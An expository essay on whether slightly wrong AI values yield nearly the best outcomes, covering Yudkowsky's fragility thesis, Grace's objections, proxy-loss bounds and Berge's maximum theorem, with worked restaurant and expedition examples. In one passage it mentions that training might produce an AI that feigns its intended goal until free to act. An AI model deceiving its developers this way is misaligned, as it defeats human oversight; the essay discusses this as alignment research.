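# When nearly right objectives lead to nearly best outcomes: continuity arguments about AI values

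## The claim that nearly right values give nearly the best outcomes

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Nobody has written human values down exactly, and machine learning, which fits a system to examples, reproduces its target only approximately. An AI that acts on learned values will therefore probably act on values somewhat different from the ones its makers intended. Researchers disagree about how much the difference would matter if such an AI came to steer the long-run future. Value fragility is the thesis that a future shaped by values even slightly different from ours would contain almost nothing we value. The opposing view rests on a continuity argument, which holds that slightly wrong values lead to a slightly worse future. In the mathematical sense used here, an output depends continuously on an input if one can make the change in the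 output as small as one likes by making the change in the input small enough. Both positions concern what an AI would do with control of the future, not whether it would gain control.

### Yudkowsky's fragility thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the thesis in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail, along with the higher standards by which people revise them. In his best-known example, a mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. A second mind values the feelings of discovery and love but does not care whether anyone has discovered or loved anything, so it lives in its own illusions. A third has every human value except the value of conscious experience,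 and it fills the universe with real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether this third mind is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that the human appetite for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution that other minds need not share. He expected readers to reply that boredom must be universal because it is useful. Some exploration is useful to nearly any agent, because an agent cannot find the best option without looking. But an agent that explores only for this reason will stop once exploring is no longer useful, and will then repeat the best thing it has found. A mind without an appetite for novelty would also have no motive to acquire one.

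This shows only that nobody would have aimed the future at human values, not that the future would be worthless. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has suggested a simple reason why it would be: making a universe even decent by human standards takes resources, and most other goals would be better served by using those resources for something else.

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the essay's reputation suggests, because it covers only some errors. He wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible single blow would. Elsewhere he went further, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky imagined an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and held that the value of what the corresponding AI creates falls off rapidly as the specification is mutated. This is a claim about small errors in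 general, and the boredom example does not establish it.

### True utility, proxy and loss

Suppose a woman asks a friend to book a restaurant for her birthday dinner. The *true utility*, U, is how good the evening would be for her at each restaurant. The friend doesn't know U, so he scores the restaurants on food, service and price. His score is the *proxy*, V, meaning the function that someone actually optimizes and that approximates the true utility. Both U and V run from 0 to 10.

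| Restaurant | True utility (U) | Friend's score (V) | Free table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Grill | 9.0 | 8.7 | Yes |
| Olive Tree | 8.8 | 8.9 | Yes |
| Station Café | 6.0 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Saffron House | 1.0 | 9.6 | No |

The *reachable set* is everything the optimizer can bring about, here the three restaurants with a free table. A *maximizer* of V is an option in the reachable set with the highest V. The word also refers to an agent that always picks such an option. The friend is such an agent, so he books Olive Tree. The *loss*, which many papers call regret, is U(x\*) − U(y), where x\* is the reachable option with the highest true utility U and y is the one with the highest proxy utility V. Here the loss is 9.0 − 8.8 = 0.2, so the friend's choice is only slightly worse than the best one.

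Saffron House cooks everything in peanut oil, and one of the guests has a severe peanut allergy, which the friend's score does not account for. While the restaurant is full, this omission causes no loss. If a table becomes free, he books it and the loss jumps to 8.0, although his scoring has not changed. So knowing how wrong a proxy is does not tell us how much is lost by optimizing it, or the reverse, unless we also know something about which options the optimizer can reach.

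### Grace's three claims

In a 2019 essay, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned the fragility thesis, doubting that even the slightest difference between a description of the good and the good itself would mean losing everything. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, put the objection more fully, in a long list of gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. The objection contains three claims, any one of which could be true even if the others were false.

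Grace argues that some distance from one's own values is tolerable. People already differ from one another, so "human values" cover a region rather than a point, and an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than rule by some other human. She concludes that an argument for doom must show that alignment will not be close enough, not just that it will be imperfect, and nobody knows how close is close enough. But by "broadly fine" she means no worse than what one should otherwise expect without AI. Loss, as defined above, measures the shortfall from the best reachable outcome, so a future could pass her test and still have a large loss.

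Grace also argues that training may leave only a small distance, d, between an AI's values and human values. Two things could increase d: a finite number of examples never determines a function exactly, and training might accidentally produce a system that has a quite different goal, understands its situation, and feigns the intended goal until it is free to act. She grants that d could be almost anything if the system is feigning. If developers avoid that, she thinks d could plausibly be very small, since more data shrinks it and people too seem to learn much of their morality from examples. She challenges readers to describe a utility function that would be disastrous even though it is so close to a human one that an AI ends up with it after a great deal of training. A slightly different concept of justice, or a little more weight on satisfaction relative to joy, would not obviously be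 disastrous.

Grace also questions the evidence that value is fragile. Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a component of human values entirely, so they show, in her words, that "value is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". They are weak evidence about smaller errors, which seem more relevant to a system that learns to imitate something from a mass of data. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept believing value was fragile after the methods had changed.

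She is right about the logic of the examples. But if nobody has shown that small perturbations are ruinous, it does not follow that they are harmless.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the optimistic position needs four premises:

1. Training gives an AI a proxy V that lies only a small distance from the true utility U.
2. The distance remains small over everything the AI can reach once it acts in the world, including outcomes unlike any in its training.
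3. When V lies that close to U across the reachable set, the outcome that maximizes V has nearly the highest U available, so the loss is small.
4. A loss of that size still leaves a future that people have reason to call nearly the best.

The conclusion is that an AI with slightly wrong values would bring about a future nearly as good as the best one it could reach.

The step from a small distance to a small loss is mathematical, so one can prove it or find a counterexample once the distance and the reachable set are specified. Claims about what training produces are empirical, and deciding which losses count as small is partly an ethical question. Objections to the conclusion have therefore targeted different steps. Yudkowsky disputes the mathematical step in his remark about mutated happiness. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares later rely more on a claim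 about training. On their account, training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that merely happen to produce rewarded behaviour, so the AI would not start out close to human values in any lasting sense. Carlsmith responds in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that he thinks the concern is serious but finds it less worrying than they do, especially for AIs of intermediate capability.

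### What changes, and what happens next

Turner reviewed Grace's 2019 essay and the discussion beneath it, and concluded that many of the participants were arguing about different claims. He said fragility measures how sensitive the final outcome, judged by human standards, is to a particular kind of change in the starting conditions, given the process that leads from one to the other. The phrase "value is fragile" doesn't specify the kind of change or the process. There is no reason to expect the outcome to be as sensitive to changes in a learning system's training data as to changes in a finished maximizer's utility function.

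The restaurant example shows how much the selection process matters. Suppose now that a thousand restaurants have free tables and Saffron House has the highest score. Two friends use the same proxy, with the same error. The one who always takes the top scorer will book Saffron House, while the one who picks at random from the hundred top scorers has a one in a hundred chance of booking it.

Much of the disagreement over whether value is fragile comes from different expectations about how AI systems will gain power. Somebody who expects a single AI to gain power suddenly and then maximize its objective will say that value is fragile, while somebody who expects many partly aligned systems to spread gradually, with laws and incentives holding them roughly in line, will say that it isn't. They may agree about value itself. Grace had already made part of this point in 2019, arguing that if people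 keep the ability to modify AI systems, what matters is how fast errors push the world off course compared with how fast people can correct them. Turner proposed asking separately which errors ruin the outcome under a given process, which processes tolerate a given set of errors, and what people will actually build.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had raised a different difficulty in the discussion of Grace's essay. Calling two sets of values "close" assumes a way of measuring the distance between them, and nobody has supplied one. Two things may be close as human concepts but far apart in a neural network's internal representation, or the reverse. He argued that human value certainly is fragile by many mathematically simple measures.

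Suppose the friend's score is off by 0.2 for 999 of the thousand restaurants and by 8.6 for Saffron House. The *average error*, with every restaurant counted equally, is about 0.21. The *uniform error*, the largest gap anywhere in the reachable set, is 8.6. Whether the proxy is nearly right depends on the measure. Yudkowsky and Grace may likewise mean different things by "nearly right". Yudkowsky's example of a mind that lacks only boredom suggests counting the items in a description, and by that count the mind is very close to human. Grace is thinking of quantities that are each slightly off, and by that measure a missing item can be a large error.

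Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that a distance need not be simple, because machine learning can learn one. Simple rules for recognizing speech or objects would also be fragile, yet learned systems do both tasks well. Wentworth did not dispute that such systems predict well, but he worried that one could do so and still treat as similar two things that a person would find disastrously different, without anyone being able to tell. Shah was forecasting what will probably happen, while Wentworth was asking what anyone could verify in advance. The record of machine learning gives some reason for optimism about the outcome, but that record alone cannot guarantee it.

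Turner and Wentworth ended up with fairly similar views. Wentworth wanted to keep the process out of the definition so that one answer about fragility could apply to many scenarios, each with its own measure of distance. If a single AI takes over, the relevant distance probably depends on what that AI represents as similar, while in an economy of competing AI-run firms it might depend on profit. Turner agreed to a version of the question that both could use: if the choice is limited to world-states that the process makes reachable, for which errors is a maximizer of V nearly a maximizer of U? Wentworth sketched a toy answer based on the curvature of U near its peak, but said the model had many problems.

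Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, include both ingredients in their definitions. A "proxy condition" is what training guarantees about the similarity of V to U, which is the part Wentworth found missing. An "optimizer" of power k shifts a starting probability distribution over states of the world towards high V. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same, the expected value of V never falls as k rises, and as k grows without limit almost all the probability ends up where V is close to its highest level. One simple optimizer multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(kV(x)) and rescales the results to add up to one.

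Cross and colleagues then call V catastrophic for U if the expected value of U falls to its lowest possible level as k grows, from every starting distribution and under every such optimizer. This definition is demanding, since it excludes a proxy that ruins the world under some optimizers but improves it under others. It also describes an outcome worse than Yudkowsky's dull universe, because the lowest possible value of U may be well below its value in an empty universe. A milder version, in which the expected value of U ends up no higher than some chosen level η, is closer to what he had in mind.

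Once the distance is explicit, the two sides agree on more than they appear to. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) defend the view that current alignment techniques are likely to end in catastrophe, but they accept the continuity argument for one kind of error. They write that if V differs from U by at most a small amount ε in every state, then optimizing V is almost optimal for U, with a loss that grows only in proportion to ε. They deny that training produces errors of that kind. They expect it to produce an objective that is close to perfect in situations people can easily understand and completely wrong in some others.

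## When the error is small for every option

The result that Jenner and Treutlein concede needs only arithmetic. Suppose that V differs from U by at most ε everywhere in the reachable set. As before, x\* is the best reachable outcome, and x̂ will stand for the one with the highest proxy score. Then the loss, U(x\*) − U(x̂), is at most 2ε. The proof takes three lines:

1. U(x\*) ≤ V(x\*) + ε, because V underrates the best outcome by at most ε.
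2. V(x\*) ≤ V(x̂), because x̂ has the highest proxy score.
3. V(x̂) ≤ U(x̂) + ε, because V overrates the chosen outcome by at most ε.

Together these give U(x\*) ≤ U(x̂) + 2ε.

Take three options with true utilities of 10, 9.8 and 2, and a proxy whose errors never exceed 0.3.

| Option | True utility (U) | Lowest possible V | Highest possible V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| B | 9.8 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
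| C | 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

B can score higher than A, in which case the agent chooses B and loses 0.2 in true utility. The agent cannot choose C, because C's highest possible score is 7.4 below A's lowest. The errors would have to reach 4 before C could tie with A. In general, an agent that maximizes V can choose an option only if that option's true utility is within 2ε of the best.

No smaller multiple of ε bounds the loss in every case. Suppose there are just two options, worth 10 and 9.4, and V scores the better one 0.3 too low and the worse one 0.3 too high. Both score 9.7, and an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 0.6, which is 2ε. The loss can be nearly as large without a tie. If the worse option is worth 9.41 and V still scores it 0.3 too high, it scores 9.71, so the agent chooses it and loses 0.59.

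The bound on lost utility shrinks continuously to zero as ε does, but this step doesn't require U or V to be continuous. Both may change sharply from one outcome to the next, and there need not be any notion of nearness between outcomes. The agent also doesn't have to find the exact maximizer. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) includes a version for approximate optimizers, in which a choice that scores within ε′ of the highest proxy score has true utility within ε′ + 2ε of the best. But the bound concerns only how good the chosen outcome is, so A and B might be completely different worlds. Determining how far the choice itself moves requires further conditions, such as those of Berge's maximum theorem.

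### The two errors that matter

The 2ε bound treats every outcome alike, but most of the errors never enter the calculation. The loss breaks up exactly into three terms:

U(x\*) − U(x̂) = [U(x\*) − V(x\*)] + [V(x\*) − V(x̂)] + [V(x̂) − U(x̂)]

The middle term cannot be positive, since x̂ has the highest proxy score. Dropping it leaves a sharper bound:

loss ≤ [U(x\*) − V(x\*)] + [V(x̂) − U(x̂)]

The loss is at most the amount by which V underrates the best outcome plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one.

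In the restaurant example, the friend underrates Harbour Grill by 0.3 and overrates Olive Tree by 0.1. When Saffron House is full, the two-point bound is therefore 0.4, the 2ε bound is 0.6, and the actual loss is 0.2. If Saffron House has a free table, the uniform error rises to 8.6 and the 2ε bound to 17.2, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 10. The two-point bound is then 8.9, close to the actual loss of 8.0.

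The signs of the errors matter as well as their sizes, because the agent loses value only when the errors differ between options. If V overrates every option by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the agent chooses the best option. If V never underrates an option and never overrates one by more than ε, the loss is at most ε, half the general bound.

Underrating the best outcome is also usually less dangerous than overrating a bad one. The inequality still holds if we replace x\* with any other reachable outcome z: the chosen outcome is worse than z by at most the amount by which V underrates z plus the amount by which it overrates x̂. Suppose a proxy scores the other options in the table correctly but gives A a score of 0. The agent picks B and loses 0.2, and an even lower score for A would not increase the loss. If the proxy instead gives C a score of 11, the agent picks C and loses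 8. The loss stays small even when a proxy underrates many good outcomes, as long as it accurately scores one that is nearly as good and overrates no bad outcome enough to rank it first.

Only the errors at x\* and x̂ matter, but nobody knows in advance which outcomes these are. Finding x\* would require knowing U, and x̂ depends on V's errors. Vouching for a proxy before an agent optimizes it therefore requires limiting the error at every outcome the agent might choose. A low average error is not enough, because the agent may choose one of the few outcomes where the error is large.

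Operations researchers faced the same problem when they replaced a complicated objective with one simple enough to compute. In *Objective function approximations in mathematical programming*, Geoffrion (1977) bounded in advance the error that such a replacement can cause, and used the bound to rank candidate replacements. For practical purposes, his ranking agrees with the Chebyshev criterion, which prefers the approximation with the smallest maximum gap from the original.

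The arguments so far assume that V is close to U. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) instead derive the closeness from training data, in a simple setting. An expert scores demonstrations of a task, and the learner fits a reward function to those scores, then follows the policy (the rule for choosing an action in each situation) that collects the most fitted reward. Let δ be the largest error in the expert's scores and ε the largest misfit between those scores and the learned function. Burchfiel and his co-authors prove that the loss is at most 2(δ + ε), using the error at only two policies, the truly best one and the chosen one. If the expert rounds to whole stars, δ can be as large as half a star, so a learner that fits the ratings to within 0.1 stars would lose at most 1.2 stars.

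Their theorem describes each policy by its expected totals of certain features, such as time spent on road or on grass. It requires the totals of both policies to be weighted averages of the totals in the demonstrations. This matters for the optimistic argument because the guarantee weakens outside that region. If a policy accumulates three times as much of every feature as some demonstration did, the allowance for error may be three times as large. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already has, so it gives no guarantee if those features leave out something valuable.

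### Decisions over time

An AI that steered the future would make a long series of decisions, and small errors might pile up. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to maximize reward, has a standard model of such a series. At each step the agent receives a reward, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times as much as one received now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards.

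Suppose the agent knows how its actions affect the world, and its reward function is off by at most ε for every action in every situation. Its estimate of any policy's value is then off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). The earlier proof now applies to whole policies instead of single outcomes, with ε/(1 − γ) in place of ε, so the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024) set out this doubling argument in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) combines the same two value errors and also allows for an agent that optimizes its estimated reward imperfectly.

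With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 2, and the largest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.999, could lose up to 20 out of a possible 1,000. The bound is always a fraction 2ε of the maximum total, so a longer horizon increases the possible loss only in absolute terms.

A choice between two permanent situations reaches this limit. One gives a reward of 0.51 per step and the other gives 0.49, but a reward function with errors of 0.01 assigns 0.50 to both. An agent that settles in the worse one loses 0.02 at every step, for a discounted total of 2 when γ = 0.99. The errors add up in this example, but they do not compound, because misjudging the reward for a step does not change where a given policy leads.

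Mistakes about the consequences of actions do compound. Suppose the agent also misplaces up to half a percent of the probability when it predicts each next state. After 100 steps, the predicted and actual distributions over states may overlap by only about 61 percent. The standard result on such errors is the simulation lemma. With the numbers above, its original form would raise the limit on the loss from 2 to 101, more than the 100 at stake. Lobel and Parr prove a tighter bound on the error in one policy's value, and doubling it gives a limit of about 68. That may still overstate the loss, because they prove the bound is tight for the value of a single policy, not for the gap between two. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes reward error as less severe than errors in an agent's model of the world. The continuity argument is therefore limited in scope, since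 an AI with almost perfect values could still do badly because it misunderstood what its actions would bring about.

The survey also notes that a limit on the model's error across every state and action is hard to achieve or even to check, because the training data depend on the policy that collected them. The assumption about rewards has the same form and the same difficulty.

### Putting two utility functions on one scale

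An error of 0.3 means something in the restaurant example because both scores run from 0 to 10. Utilities in general have no such scale. In standard decision theory, a utility function represents an agent's preferences among gambles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes it as unique only up to positive affine transformation. This means that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, gives a function that represents the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly put zero in different places and have degrees of different sizes.

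So the raw difference between two utility functions can mislead in both directions. If the friend multiplies all his scores by 100, he will still book Olive Tree, but the largest gap among the three available restaurants rises from 0.3 to 881.2. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse case. If we shrink a reward function until all its values are tiny, it and its negative can be as close together as we like, yet they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders, apart from ties. The 2ε bound still holds, but it rules nothing out because it allows a loss larger than the whole range of the shrunken utilities.

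The remedy is to compare the error with the range of U, its highest value minus its lowest. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (Troffaes, 2012) does this to replace decision problems that have infinitely many possible states with finite ones that a computer can handle. It defines ε as a fraction of the range, so ε does not depend on the choice of zero and unit. When the probabilities are exact, a decision that is best under the approximate utilities falls short of the truly best one by at most 2ε times the range.

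The choice of range is partly a matter of judgement. Cross and colleagues use two conventions in different parts of their work. In one, 0 stands for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best, whether or not either can happen. In the other, they rescale each value function so that its lowest value across the states of the world is 0 and its highest is 1. The difference matters even for the birthday dinner, where a loss of 0.2 is 2 percent of the original ten-point scale but 6.7 percent of the range among the three restaurants with free tables, which runs from 6.0 to 9.0.

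For the long-run future, whether the bound is reassuring could depend on what the error is compared with. Suppose that an empty universe is worth 0, the best reachable future is worth 1, and the worst, full of suffering, is worth −99. The range is 100, so even if the error ε is only half a percent of the range, the bound of 2ε is 1, the entire difference between the best reachable future and an empty universe. An optimist who relies on a small ε therefore has to say how small it is compared with the differences people care about, not just with the worst thing that could happen.

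Over a series of decisions, even two reward functions on the same scale can differ in ways that don't affect choice. One might add a bonus for entering a room and subtract it when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. The rewards at individual steps would look quite wrong, but the ranking of policies would stay the same. Skalse and colleagues remove differences of this kind, rescale what remains, and then measure the distance between the two functions. They prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss. This partly supplies the measure that Wentworth said was missing from the debate over fragility. But their proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and calculating the distance requires knowing how each action changes the world.

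## Berge's maximum theorem and how the best choice moves

The 2ε bound limits how much worse the chosen outcome can be, but does not determine where that outcome lies. The French mathematician Claude Berge proved the standard theorem on this question in 1959. It covers changes in both the objective and the available options, and economists use it to study how a consumer's purchases respond to prices and income.

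### Sets that vary with a parameter

A maximization problem can have several solutions, so the theorem concerns sets of solutions. A *correspondence* is a rule that assigns a set, rather than a single point, to each value of a parameter. For example, one correspondence maps each monthly income to the set of flats a tenant with that income can afford.

A set can change by gaining points or by losing them, so continuity for sets has two parts. Φ(p) denotes the set at parameter value p, and a set is open if, around each of its points, it also contains all sufficiently close points.

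- Φ is *upper hemicontinuous* at p if every open set that contains all of Φ(p) also contains all of Φ(q) for every q close enough to p. A small step away from p may remove points but cannot add any that are far from Φ(p).
- Φ is *lower hemicontinuous* at p if every open set that contains at least one point of Φ(p) also contains at least one point of Φ(q) for every q close enough to p. A small step may add points, but every point of Φ(p) still has a close neighbour in the new set.

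A correspondence is continuous if it is both upper and lower hemicontinuous (many mathematicians write "semicontinuous"). Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, illustrates the difference between the two properties with a pair of pictures. In the first, the set is {0} for t below 1 and the whole interval [0, 1] at t = 1, so the graph is a horizontal line that ends in a vertical wall. Moving t slightly below 1 removes points from the set but adds none, so the correspondence is upper but not lower hemicontinuous there. In the second, the set is [0, 1] for t below 1 and {0} at t = 1, so the graph is a filled square with only the bottom corner of its right-hand edge. Moving t slightly below 1 now adds points as far as 1 away, so the correspondence is lower but not upper hemicontinuous there.

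### The theorem

Let Φ(p) be the set of options available at p, and let u(x, p) be the value of option x at p. The theorem, in the form that Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld (2013) give in *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets*, has three conditions:

1. The value u(x, p) is continuous in x and p together.
2. Each Φ(p) is nonempty and compact. In ordinary space, a compact set is one that is bounded and contains its own boundary.
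3. The correspondence Φ is continuous.

Then the best attainable value, v(p) = max u(x, p) over x in Φ(p), is a continuous function of p. The set of maximizers, S(p), is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous. So if the options and their values change gradually, so does the best attainable value, and after a small enough change in p every best choice is close to a previous best choice.

The parameter is usually a number such as a price, but it can also be the objective itself. Suppose the reachable set is compact and fixed, and p ranges over all the continuous scoring functions on it, with uniform error as the distance between two of them. The third condition then holds because the options never change. The first also holds, because replacing U by V changes an option's score by at most the uniform error, and moving to a nearby option changes the score only slightly since the functions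 are continuous. So as the uniform error shrinks to zero, the maximizers of V get arbitrarily close to the set of maximizers of U.

In this application, v is the score that V gives to its own maximizer, but people care about the true utility of that choice. This utility approaches the best available because the choice approaches a maximizer of U and U is continuous. Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026), in *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, treat the more general case in which errors affect both the objective and the set of options. They require that when a sequence of options converges, the approximate scores of those options converge to the true score of the limit. When U is continuous, a uniform error that shrinks to zero is enough to meet this condition.

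### Why the maximizers stay close

The proof for a fixed reachable set starts with a sequence of proxies V₁, V₂, V₃, … whose uniform errors shrink to zero. Let xₖ be a maximizer of Vₖ. Because the reachable set is compact, a subsequence of the xₖ converges to some option x in the set. For any option z in the set, Vₖ(xₖ) ≥ Vₖ(z) because xₖ maximizes Vₖ. Along the subsequence, the left side tends to U(x) and the right side tends to U(z), so U(x) ≥ U(z). Hence x is a maximizer of U. The xₖ therefore cannot all stay at least some fixed distance from every maximizer of U, because x would then be at least that far from every maximizer too.

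When the options change as well, each kind of hemicontinuity prevents a different kind of jump in the best value, and Salas proves the two halves separately. Lower hemicontinuity prevents sudden drops, because something close to the old best option is still available. Upper hemicontinuity, with compactness, prevents sudden rises, because no option appears far from all the old ones.

### Jumps in the choice

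Suppose options A and B have true utilities of 1 and 0.99, but the proxy gives them 0.99 and 1. An agent that maximizes the proxy chooses B. If A and B are very different futures, its behaviour has changed completely, but the loss in true utility is only 0.01.

This is consistent with the theorem. The agent must choose A whenever the uniform error is below 0.005, half the gap between the options. Upper hemicontinuity guarantees that such a limit exists but doesn't give its size. The switch happens where A and B tie, so both are maximizers. A small change in the objective can then remove either one from the set of maximizers, but it cannot add a third option that was clearly worse.

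The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Every maximizer of V is eventually close to some maximizer of U, but a maximizer of U may have no maximizer of V near it. Cotrina and colleagues give an example in which utility rises to 1 at x = 1, falls to 0 at x = 2 and then rises again, passing 1 at x = 3. If the options run from 0 to 3, then 1 and 3 are equally good. If the range extends past 3 by any amount, the new endpoint is the only best choice.

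The best choice can also jump when the options form a continuous range. In an example from Salas, restated here as a maximization, an agent picks a level of activity y between 0 and 1 and scores it at w·y. The agent picks 0 if the weight w is negative and 1 if it is positive, and if w is zero, every level is equally good. The best attainable score is 0 for negative w and w for positive w, so it changes continuously even though the choice jumps. An agent that should have had w = −0.01 but has w = +0.01 goes from no activity to full activity and loses 0.01, measured with the correct weight.

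The set of nearly best choices often changes more smoothly than the set of best choices. Suppose the agent accepts any y that scores within 0.05 of the maximum. At w = 0.01 it accepts every level from 0 to 1, at w = 0.1 it accepts levels from 0.5 upwards, and at w = 0.5 it accepts levels from 0.9 upwards. This set changes continuously with w, so the agent can adjust its behaviour gradually where a strict maximizer would have to jump.

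When the best choice jumps, the loss can be small by one standard and large by another. Salas studies problems in which a leader sets w, a follower responds with y, and the leader wants |w| + y as small as possible. That sum is close to 0 when w is just below zero and slightly more than 1 when w is just above zero, although the follower's best score hardly changes. A slightly wrong proxy can have the same effect. The jump from A to B lowers U by 0.01, but someone whose values differ from U may find B much worse than A.

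If U has only one maximizer, the best choice is continuous at U, because the maximizers of V must approach that one option as V approaches U. One way to ensure a single maximizer is to require a single-peaked objective. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) includes a version of Berge's theorem for strongly concave objectives, which curve downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and convex sets of options, which contain every point on the line between any two of their members. If two options tied for best, the option halfway between them would be available and better than both. So there is always exactly one best choice, and it moves continuously with the parameter.

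Even then, the theorem gives no bound on how far the choice moves for a given error. That distance depends on the shape of the peak. Suppose the options run from −1 to 1, the best is at 0, and the uniform error is 0.01, so the loss is at most 0.02 whatever the shape. If U(x) = 1 − |x|, the choice can move by at most 0.02. If U(x) = 1 − x², the limit is about 0.14, and if U(x) = 1 − x¹⁰, which is nearly flat on top, it is about 0.68.

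### A threshold in true utility

The first condition fails if true utility, U, has a threshold. Suppose an expedition divides a 100 kg load between food and scientific instruments. Its members die if they take less than 50 kg of food, and otherwise each kilogram of instruments is worth one point. With x kilograms of food, U is 100 − x if x is at least 50, and 0 if it is less. The best plan takes exactly 50 kg of food and is worth 50.

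A planner who believes that 49 kg of food is enough will take 49 kg. Everyone dies, and the loss is 50. A more accurate estimate does not help if it is still too low. With an estimate of 49.99 kg, the planner takes 49.99 kg and everyone still dies. As the estimate rises towards 50 kg, the proxy comes to agree with U at every fixed amount of food, but the loss never shrinks.

The 2ε bound still holds here, since it does not require continuity. But the uniform error never falls below 50, because just under the true threshold the proxy assigns about 50 points to a plan worth nothing. So a small error in the description of a goal, here ten grams, can be a very large error in utility. Smoothing the proxy does not solve the problem, because any proxy that varies continuously with the amount of food must be wrong by at least 25 somewhere near the threshold, where true utility jumps from 0 to 50.

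The planner packs only the minimum amount of food because any more would displace instruments. Maximizers often end up exactly at such a limit for this reason, so its exact position matters a great deal. Packing slightly too much food loses little. A planner who believes that the minimum is 51 kg loses 1 point, as does one who believes it is 49 kg and adds a 2 kg margin.

Real thresholds are rarely sharp. Suppose instead that the chance of survival rises steadily from 0 at 49.9 kg to 1 at 50 kg. Expected utility is now continuous, so Berge's theorem applies. A planner who places this whole range 1 gram too low loses about 0.5 points, and an error of 10 grams loses about 5, but an error of 100 grams still loses all 50. The theorem guarantees that small enough errors do little harm, but if the utility function is steep, the errors can have to be very small.

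Cotrina and colleagues describe a more extreme failure, in which the objective contains no error. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let utility be 1 for fractions and 0 for all other numbers, such as √2 − 1. Every worthless option then has best choices arbitrarily close to it, so without continuity, being close to a best choice does not guarantee any value.

### An unlimited range of options

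The second condition, compactness, fails if the options go on for ever. Let x be any number from 0 upwards, with

U(x) = 1/(1 + x) and V(x) = U(x) + 2·min(1, θx),

where θ is a small positive number. The best option is x = 0, with a true utility of 1. The proxy adds a spurious bonus that grows with x and levels off at 2. At any particular x the bonus shrinks to nothing as θ tends to 0, so V converges to U at every point. But the maximizer of V is x = 1/θ, where the bonus reaches its full size, and this point moves further out as θ shrinks. True utility there is θ/(1 + θ), which tends to 0. The better the proxy becomes by this pointwise measure, the worse the choice.

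Now cap the options at some largest value R, which makes the reachable set compact, and keep θ fixed at 0.01.

| Largest available x (R) | Uniform error | Chosen x | True utility of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The agent chooses perfectly until R passes 49. The bonus then outweighs the difference in true utility between 0 and R, and the agent loses nearly all the true utility at once. In general the switch comes at R = 1/(2θ) − 1, so a proxy ten times as accurate, with θ = 0.001, leads to perfect choices until R = 499.

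For any fixed cap, a small enough θ removes the loss, as Berge's theorem implies, but for any fixed θ below one half, a large enough cap brings it back. An optimist who cites the theorem therefore assumes that the proxy improves while the options stay the same. The reverse happens if an AI's objective is fixed at the end of training and its reach then grows.

If the set of choices is not compact, there may be no best choice. Cotrina and colleagues give the example of a true utility that is 0 everywhere on the real line and a proxy that gives each point x a score of |x|/k. As k grows, the proxy converges to the true utility at every point. But for every k, the proxy's scores rise without limit as x moves away from 0, so no choice scores highest.

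*Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (2016) describes the need for compact sets of actions as the major limitation of Berge's theorems, and mathematicians have found several ways to relax it. In *Berge's Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets*, Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012) restrict the objective instead of the options. Restated for maximization, their condition is that, for any score level and any compact range of parameters, the combinations of parameter and option that score at least that high form a compact set. This prevents attractive options from running off to infinity as the parameter changes. The condition has to hold for all the parameters jointly, because the best value can still jump when each objective meets a condition of this kind on its own, as in an example they cite by Luque-Vásquez and Hernández-Lerma. The 2013 work by Feinberg and colleagues proves a full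 maximum theorem along these lines, showing that the best value is continuous and the set of maximizers is upper hemicontinuous.

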